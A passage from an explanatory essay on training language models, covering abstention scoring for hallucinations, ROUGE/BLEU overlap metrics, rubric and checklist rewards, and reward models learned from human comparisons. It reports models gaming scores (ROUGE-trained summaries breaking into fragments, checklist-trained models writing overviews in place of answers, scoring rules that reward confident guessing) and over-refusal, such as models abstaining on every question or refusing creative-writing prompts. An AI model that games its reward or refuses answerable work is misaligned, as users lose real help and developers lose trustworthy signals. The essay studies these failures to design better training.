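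The method also has a drawback outside factual questions. On a test of 541 prompts with precise instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30, most of which asked for creative writing.

These comparisons change several things at once, so Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the share of known claims. Every version of the training data used the same prompts and had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

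| Known claims in the demonstrations | Supported claims, WildHalu | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 97 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 45 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 22 | 4 |

The result supports Schulman's argument. Surprisingly, demonstrations with half their claims unknown did as much harm as those with all their claims unknown. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and the average number of claims per answer also varied, from 16.5 in the first row to 12.6 in the last.

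All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose other demonstrations stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. Forgetting alone does not easily explain this, since a model that has lost some of its knowledge has more reason to refuse. The other two seem instead to have learned a habit of answering whether or not they know the facts, probably because their demonstrations gave confident answers in both cases.

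### When the score itself rewards guessing

Replacing demonstrations with a score does not necessarily remove the incentive to guess, as Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argued in 2025. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on that work, Vempala argues that training after pretraining encourages hallucination because it penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error. A student should answer every question on an exam that scores wrong answers the same as blanks, and a model scored on accuracy has the same incentive to guess.

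Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, so training favours "I don't know", which still scores 0.

For a penalty of $\lambda$ and a probability $q$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

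$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Score for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 30% | Better choice at 30% | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Guess | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.125 | Guess | 20% |
| −1 | −0.40 | Abstain | 50% |
| −3 | −1.80 | Abstain | 75% |

A developer can therefore choose the penalty to suit the use. A pub quiz might need no penalty, whereas a question about drug doses might justify a large one.

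Scoring also works when the trainer doesn't know which facts the model has learned. Suppose the model tries a question ten times and gets it right three times. With a penalty of 1, its attempts average −0.4, and training shifts it toward abstaining on that question. If it gets another question right nine times out of ten, its attempts average 0.8, and training shifts it toward answering. The trainer still needs the correct answer, but uses it to mark the model's attempts instead of giving it to the model to copy. Goldberg suggested in 2023 that a language model could do the marking by comparing each attempt with the human answer.

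### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the score of 1, 0 and −1 on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. One of their results is a close test of Schulman's prediction. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate correct answers raised its average share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2% when it had to answer from memory. Its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, which is worse than in the invented example above.

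Reinforcement learning with the three-way score cut wrong answers to 20.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 31.0%, so nearly all the improvement came from replacing errors with "I don't know". When the model could read retrieved documents, right answers on questions from the training benchmark also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, while wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

Wei and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on accuracy alone, scoring an abstention −1 like any error. Without documents, Llama's accuracy rose to 36.7%, but its wrong answers rose to 63.3% and it stopped abstaining. This training still taught guessing, even though it used the model's own samples and an answer key. The difference came from penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions, and reinforcement learning was only the means of applying that penalty.

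*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Imitating correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on accuracy alone | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
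| Reinforcement learning with scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

In this study, accuracy-only training reduced wrong answers because the model got better at the questions. But the model never said that it didn't know, and it answered 43.7% of all the questions incorrectly.

The three-way score had the opposite fault. Early in training, when some of the model's samples for a question were abstentions, the others were most often all wrong. Abstaining always scored higher in those cases, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to answer. In runs with small batches, it soon abstained on every question. After that, all its samples got the same score, so it stopped learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

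KARL avoids the trap by making the score depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. Abstaining receives the same penalty as a wrong answer if at least one attempt is right, and the full reward if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use an accuracy-only score, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to abstain.

This is a generous definition of knowing. A model with a 30% chance of being right will get at least one of eight attempts right 94% of the time, so KARL will usually reward it for guessing, whereas the plain three-way score would favour abstaining. Compared with that score, KARL raises right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 5.2, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability measure adopted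 from Xu and colleagues, but that ranking depends on the measure's assumption about how harmful wrong answers are.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, show that a model's behaviour depends strongly on the exact scores. They kept 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers to medical exam questions and varied the score for "I don't know". At −0.5, answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%, which is the chance from blind guessing among four options. Both models they tested stopped abstaining altogether. At 0, the threshold rises to 50%, and a model that had started with 47% accuracy abstained on 78% of questions, while one that had started with 68% abstained on 16%. At 0.3, the weaker model abstained every time. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the differences are large.

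A model that abstains every time has failed to sort the questions it can answer from those it can't. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains when training should collapse into constant abstention. It compares the reward for a reply that no checker verifies, such as "I don't know", with the average reward for a checked attempt. One of the models was right on 70% of the grade-school math problems it attempted, so attempts get more reward on average as long as "I don't know" gets less than 0.7 of the reward for a right answer. In seven sets of experiments, no run collapsed if attempts had the higher average reward at the start. On some tasks, a run could recover even if attempts started with a slightly lower average reward, because training improved the model's attempts before it stopped making them.

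Ideally, one model would adjust its caution to the user's needs. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence in the prompt, but in an early attempt to train a model this way, the error rate hardly changed with the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure mainly to a common step that rescales the scores for each question and so hides the size of the penalty. They removed that step and also limited the largest penalties. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points short of the highest target.

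### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

Recall Rewrite reduced false claims with supervised fine-tuning alone, which is a counterexample to Goldberg's conclusion that "we must use RL training" for factual questions. Becker and colleagues also compared it with the public versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, released after each stage of training. The share of supported claims in biographies was 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 45.7% after training on preferences and 51.8% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same pretrained model, reached 47.3%, and on WildHalu it beat all three versions. The training data differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

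The supervised repairs all require testing what this particular model knows. Recall Rewrite, for example, needs ten answers from the model for every claim. Becker and colleagues tried skipping this step and using the model's own answers as demonstrations, on the theory that they would contain only what it knows. The share of supported claims did not improve, because the model's answers also contained inventions.

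An older fix, R-Tuning, replaces the answers to questions that the model cannot answer with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues built a version that sampled 256 answers to each question and made this replacement only if all of them were wrong. This test is lenient, because a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least one correct answer and being treated as known. The model then trains on a confident answer to it.

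R-Tuning also tends to generalize poorly to other kinds of questions. When Wei and colleagues tested their R-Tuning version of Llama on grade-school math, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% for the original model and 84.6% for the model trained with the three-way score. An and Xu (2025) found a similar gap in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* when they trained a Llama model on questions about relations between facts and tested it on general trivia. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 26.3% with R-Tuning, but only to 61.7% with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for being "sure" when most of its sampled answers agreed.

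One reason may be that a probe describes the model before training, while reinforcement learning takes new samples as the model changes. Wei and colleagues suggest this is why adding their probe's results to the three-way score brought no improvement. But the three-way score also transferred poorly in some of Gao and colleagues' tests, so fresh sampling is not a complete answer.

Whether Goldberg's "must" is right depends partly on what counts as reinforcement learning. The post uses the term for any method that relies on an external score. Recall Rewrite nearly fits that definition, because it samples the model's answers and has another model judge them before supervised training begins. Goldberg was right that a trainer cannot fix this problem without finding out what the model says. But the trainer can use that information to rewrite the demonstrations without running a reinforcement-learning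 algorithm.

Reinforcement learning may need demonstrations as well. Goldberg warned that if a model never says "I don't know", there are no such answers to reward. Jha and colleagues saw this happen on open-ended math problems, where their model abstained 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning and never afterwards. When they first fine-tuned it on data with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions, it abstained on 39% of the problems after reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, right answers fell sharply, from 66% to 35%, while wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%. Schulman had proposed the same order, using demonstrations to teach a model how to express doubt and then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

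All these scores depended on reference answers, so they say little about whether human feedback would work as well. In Wei and colleagues' tests from memory, a standard RLHF baseline left Llama with slightly more wrong answers than it had before, 57.8% against 53.1%. Raters may not notice an error in a fluent answer. Suppose they catch a share $c$ of the wrong answers and score the rest as if they were right. At 30% confidence, a guess then earns

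$$0.3 + 0.7\,[(1-c) - c] = 1 - 1.4c,$$

which is below zero only if $c$ is greater than about 0.71. If raters miss more than roughly three errors in ten, a score designed to discourage guessing will reward it.

Long answers are harder to judge, because a rater may have to find one false sentence among thirty true ones and then decide how much it matters. Schulman said in 2023 that RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also said that OpenAI's reward model could predict which of two answers was better but gave no useful estimate of how much better.

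## Trying to write the quality down as a formula

With a written formula, a program computes a number from the text, perhaps with the help of the prompt or a reference answer, and training pushes that number up. The number has to rise and fall with the quality. More exactly, whenever people would prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$, the formula $r$ has to give

$$r(x, y_1) > r(x, y_2).$$

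This has to hold for the answers the model will write after training, which may be very different from the ones the developer had in mind.

Training pushes a model toward high-scoring answers, so a rare mistake in the formula matters. Suppose a formula ranks most answers well but gives the highest score to one kind of nonsense, which makes up 1% of a model's samples. A developer who reads twenty samples will probably miss it. But if they draw 100 samples and keep the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping nonsense is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

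### Faults that a program can count

Some faults are easy to write a rule against. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) noticed that human-written summaries in two news datasets almost never contained the same three-word sequence twice. Their model often repeated itself, so during generation they gave zero probability to any word that would complete a repeated three-word sequence.

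Length can also go into a formula. A translation system usually searches for the most probable translation, and every extra word multiplies in another probability below one, so the search favours translations that are too short. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) corrects for this by dividing the log-probability of a translation of $n$ words by

$$\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

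Suppose a six-word translation has a log-probability of −6.0 and a ten-word one has −6.3, so the search would choose the shorter one. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the scores become −5.31 and −5.25, and the longer one wins. The researchers added a second term that penalizes a translation for skipping words of the original. With both terms at a strength of 0.2, the system's BLEU score, an automatic measure explained below, rose from 30.3 to 31.4 on an English–French test. Even a sensible penalty needs tuning, since the score fell to 27.2 at a strength of 1.0.

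These rules work because the fault is visible in the text itself and good answers rarely have it. A list of banned words works for the same reason. However, a rule of this kind can only remove bad answers. Suppose a developer trains on nothing but penalties:

$$r(y) = -a \cdot (\text{repeated sequences}) - b \cdot (\text{words over the limit}) - c \cdot (\text{banned words}).$$

The highest possible score is zero, and an empty answer gets it. A minimum length would exclude the empty answer but not a tidy eighty-word answer on the wrong subject. To reward content, the formula needs some information about what a good answer contains.

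### Overlap with a reference text

The usual source of that information is an answer that a person has already written. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with human-written ones, as *ROUGE* (2004) describes. For sequences of $n$ words, called n-grams, the basic version is

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also appear in the summary}}{\text{n-grams of the reference}}.$$

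Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often combine these fractions with the fraction of the summary's own n-grams that also appear in the reference, so that a very long summary has no advantage.

BLEU, the equivalent for translation, starts from the candidate translation. It takes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's n-grams that appear in the reference, for lengths one to four, and combines them:

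$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - R/C}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the lengths of the reference and the candidate, and the first factor lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

Neither formula contains anything about truth. Take the reference "The court rejected the company's appeal on Monday" and two possible summaries of the same article:

- False: "The court upheld the company's appeal on Monday."
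- True: "On Monday judges turned down the firm's challenge."

The false summary shares seven of the reference's eight words. The true one shares only "on", "Monday" and "the".

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 88% | 71% | 88% | 59% |
| True | 38% | 14% | 25% | 0% |

The true summary has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Adding more references or a list of synonyms would raise its score, but wouldn't lower the score of the false summary, which differs from the reference by a single word that reverses its meaning.

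A reference may also be poor. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a standard collection of news articles, uses the highlights from the news sites as its reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers rated these 5.54 out of 7 on average, but rated summaries made of the first three sentences copied from the article 6.23. The copied summaries were longer, which explained much but not all of the difference. The researchers then examined 20 cases where the labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline, and in 10 it contained information not in the article.

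Overlap is still useful for comparing systems, because a system whose summaries share more words with good ones is often better on average. But it causes problems when a model is trained to increase it.

### What happened when models trained on overlap

Paulus and colleagues first trained a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the score. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other and less likely if it scored lower. They trained a third model on a weighted sum of this objective and the imitation loss. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

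| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the best ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well but breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the imitation model's summary of the same article, probably because a name or a common word counts as a match even when the sentence around it is broken. Relevance also fell, which is more surprising because overlap should be best at measuring whether a summary covers the right content. When the researchers trained on ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many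 stopped mid-sentence.

The last row of the table is evidence for the formula. People rated the model trained with both objectives slightly higher than the imitation model on both scales, so ROUGE can help as long as another part of the training keeps the text fluent.

Google's translation researchers also kept the imitation loss while they trained on overlap. BLEU was designed for whole collections of text and works poorly on single sentences, so they scored each sentence with a variant called GLEU. It pools all n-grams of one to four words, calculates the fraction of the output's n-grams that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's that appear in the output, and takes the lower of the two. In the court example, the false summary scores 65% and the true one 15%. Training raised the BLEU score of their best English–French system from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who scored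 translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, gave the system 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after, and gave human translations 4.82.

The researchers thought that the sample might be too small, that the gain in BLEU might be too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value in a translation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had enough doubt to leave reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's much larger production data.

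Both of these studies changed the model's parameters, so a critic could blame the training algorithm rather than the formula. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with no training at all. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a model that had learned by imitation, and kept the one with the highest score. They did this once with ROUGE and again with scores learned from people's comparisons, and asked labellers to compare the chosen summaries with human-written ones. As the number of samples grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of quality. ROUGE had an unfair advantage in this contest, because computing it requires a human-written summary of the same post, which the learned scores do not use. (Learned scores also fail if a model pursues them too hard, which the next section discusses.)

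In the same study, ROUGE became less informative as models improved. When labellers chose between two summaries from imitation models, ROUGE scored their preferred summary higher about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the learned scores still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. One likely reason is that the better summaries no longer differ in whether they mention the right things, and overlap is too crude to capture the remaining differences.

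### Writing a formula for a backflip

ROUGE and BLEU are general measures, so perhaps a formula for one specific behaviour would do better. The simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to do backflips offers a small test of this. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work, the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same behaviour:

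$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,b).$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $b$ is its backward speed, and $v$ measures how hard its motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving. A robot trained on this formula learned to flip, but the researchers found its flip "a lot less elegant" than that of the robot trained on people's comparisons. Training on comparisons had also taken less than half as much human time. The formula has no term for a clean landing or good posture. Someone could add those terms, but would first have to work out what makes a flip look good.

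This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The researchers wrote the formula, made the comparisons and judged the results themselves, and they published no measurements. A later study, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), compared several training methods on the backflip, but it judged success by the handwritten formula, which measures how much each robot flips and not how elegantly.

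Christiano and colleagues have better evidence from tasks that came with a score. For a simulated four-legged robot, they asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In a single run, the robot trained on these preferences did significantly better on the task's own score than one trained on comparisons generated from that score, even though the score already included a bonus for staying upright. In the video games Breakout and Space Invaders, however, models trained on comparisons generated from the game's score never matched a model trained on the score directly. Comparisons are a poor substitute for the formula when the formula is the goal, as in a game with points.

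### Rubrics and checklists

Since 2025 researchers have returned to written criteria, but now a language model decides whether an answer meets them. A criterion can therefore be a sentence such as "explains why the patient should get only part of the dose at first", not only something a program can count. A list of such criteria for one prompt is called a rubric or a checklist.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$. A judge model sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it does not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

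$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

An answer key is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer is correct.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting too fast can do harm. The rubric has seven criteria. Using the right formula and recommending the safe dose are essential (weight 1.0 each). Three other criteria are important (0.7 each), one is optional (0.3), and one covers a pitfall to avoid (0.9), so the weights total 5.3.

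An answer could apply the formula correctly, take account of the patient's data and then recommend the full 780 units. It would meet one essential and one important criterion and score 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. A bare reply of "about 150 units" gives the safe dose but meets only one criterion, so it scores 1.0/5.3 = 0.19. The dangerous answer scores higher because a weighted sum lets good working make up for a harmful conclusion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than the fixed weights, which they call brittle.

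They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations. All the rubric results below use the overall rating.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
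| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The criteria clearly helped the judge, and rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria such as "response is concise". But HealthBench marks answers with rubrics written by doctors, which favours a model trained on rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, a fairer test, the gain over ratings without a rubric was much smaller, at most 7% in relative terms. The study also did not include a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it doesn't show that rubrics can replace those comparisons.

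*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison. For each of 130,000 real user requests, a large model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail, as weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then scored two new answers to each request on every question, marking each answer out of 100 25 times and taking the average. If a question was about something exact, such as whether a keyword appears, a program also checked it, because language models are unreliable at counting. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to favour the higher-scoring answer.

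| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

The title overstates these results. The checklist beat the reward model on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows explicit requirements. On the last two, which use general requests, the reward model (the stronger of two the researchers tried) did better, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. This is roughly what one would expect if a checklist captures the part of quality that people can put into words.

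The checklist also changed the judge's scores a lot. In one example, a user wants a greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish gave both 100.

Models can still exploit the wording of a checklist. In early runs, some learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly and suit its context. This requirement hardly defines quality, since the judge still has to decide what is direct and suitable. Gunjal and colleagues had a related difficulty with criteria that describe mistakes. Removing these criteria from the rubrics did not change the final score,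 perhaps because it is hard to predict which mistakes a model will make.

Newer work extends the approach. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that mark down faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final result is right, and reports that combining rubrics with answer keys can work better than either alone. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses subject experts to guide rubrics for training agents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) builds on the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

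Rubrics therefore change what people contribute, but people still have to write the reference answers or criteria that a model applies. The judges in both 2025 studies were chat models already trained on human preferences, so every mark depended partly on earlier human feedback. Like ROUGE, a rubric scores only finished answers, so the developer still needs a way to train the model on that score.

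### Testing a formula before training on it

A developer can find many of these problems in an afternoon by listing answers that satisfy the formula but fail the user. Suppose a bank wants a model to reply to customers whose cards have been stolen. The bank's formula requires at most 120 words, the phone number for blocking a card, the word "sorry" and no banned words.

| Reply that satisfies the formula | What could exclude it |
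|---|---|
| Says "sorry" in every sentence | A program that counts the word |
| Gives the right number but tells the customer to wait until Monday | A rubric question: does the reply tell the customer to call now? |
| Apologizes, then blames the customer for carelessness | A rubric question, if readers agree on what counts as blame |
| Says all the right things but sounds like a form letter | Perhaps only a comparison with a warmer reply |

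If a program can exclude everything on the list, the formula may be enough, and it will be cheaper and more consistent than any judge. If the remaining failures can be turned into questions that two readers would answer the same way, a rubric is worth trying. Comparisons are worth collecting for failures that people notice only when they see a better answer next to a worse one. The developer should also run the formula on replies that people already like, because it would reject a kind reply that never uses the word "sorry".

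No list will include every failure, but sampling the model's replies can reveal more. The developer can sample 200 replies to the same message, as Stiennon and colleagues did on a larger scale, and ask people to compare the ten that score highest on the formula to ten picked at random. If people don't prefer the high-scoring replies, training on the formula is unlikely to produce replies they prefer.

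## Learning the score from people's comparisons

Each time people choose between one of the bank's high-scoring replies and a random one, they test the formula and also provide a little evidence about what makes a reply good. With enough choices, a developer can train a reward model to supply the score without anyone having to write down what the people were looking for.

Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts. For each post they took summaries from several sources, including the model in training, the model it had started from and the person who wrote the post. A labeller read two of them and picked the better one. The researchers then gave their fine-tuned language model an extra layer that outputs a single number. They trained this reward model to give the chosen summary the higher number, and used it to score new summaries during reinforcement learning. Labellers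 could then compare summaries from the improved model to start the cycle again.

Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The added layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Because pretraining shaped the list, it can carry information about topic, wording and tone that nobody had to program.

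### Why people compare instead of writing or rating

Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, and it directs labellers' effort to mistakes this particular model makes. A demonstration, by contrast, may show the model something it already does. But the summarization study doesn't prove that comparisons are the better use of a labeller's time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations to test against them.

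Labellers could rate each summary instead, but people use scales differently. Suppose a strict labeller gives two summaries 3 and 4 out of 7, while a lenient one gives two others 5 and 6. A model trained on the raw numbers would learn to score the lenient labeller's worse summary above the strict labeller's better one, though it may not be better. If each labeller only picks the better of two summaries, this difference in strictness doesn't affect the data.

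Stiennon and colleagues defend their choice of comparisons only in a footnote that cites other work, so the case for comparisons rests more on this reasoning than on their data. Comparisons and ratings can even give opposite results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments going back to 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher rating. Those experiments don't settle whether the choice or the rating showed the real preference.

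A bare choice also leaves out how much better the winner was, and whether both responses were excellent or both were useless. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore gave annotators six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and a separate option for pairs where neither was valid.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of people preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

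$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller will choose the first. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 3 means about 95%.

Training uses the same negative logarithm as imitation, but applies it to the labeller's choice instead of to the next token. If $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the other one, the loss is

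$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chose the first answer and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they chose the second. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than twice as much as an expected one. If 69% of labellers choose the first answer, the gradients cancel on average at a score difference of 0.8.

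This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the choices as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which at least gives each score a reference point.

The model also makes a testable prediction, which real preferences may not match. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, the score differences add up to 1.6, so the model predicts they will prefer A to C 83% of the time.

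### How much data, and how far judges agree

The summarization dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. Doubling the data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting labellers' choices, and doubling the size of the model added about 1.8. If that trend continued, improving accuracy by five points through data alone would take more than twenty times as many comparisons. There also seems to be a minimum amount of data needed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found, in experiments with simulated labels, that reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

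Much of the money spent on more recent datasets goes toward hiring qualified judges. Wang and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons, using three to five annotators for each and more than 6,400 in all. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

Even careful judges often disagree. In the summarization study, labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time (±4 points). These ranges overlap, so the two rates could be equal.

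These figures imply a limit on any reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose all judges share the same tendencies, and each independently picks the more popular answer in a pair with probability $p$. Two judges then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 73% when $p$ is about 0.84. Even a perfect model of these judges would match any one judge's choices at most about 84% of the time.

People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that many slight preferences are close to random.

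Published agreement figures can look much better than this, partly because the publishers filter the annotations first. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before calculating it, they kept only the three annotations of each pair that agreed best, then dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. Their earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, scores 0.88 after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a figure of 0.39 for the related HelpSteer2 data with all the annotations kept. That figure is based on differences between separate ratings rather than direct comparisons, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

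Despite the noise, reward models learn something about content. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that the wrong person did or felt something. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time.

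### What a single score cannot hold

Suppose three people judge three replies to someone who is thinking of leaving a job. One reply is blunt, one is cautious and one is sympathetic.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Cautious | Sympathetic |
| Ben | Cautious | Sympathetic | Blunt |
| Chloe | Sympathetic | Blunt | Cautious |

Ana and Chloe prefer blunt to cautious, Ana and Ben prefer cautious to sympathetic, and Ben and Chloe prefer sympathetic to blunt. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the two-thirds majority preferences form a cycle. No three scores can match them, because blunt would have to score above cautious, cautious above sympathetic, and sympathetic above blunt. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

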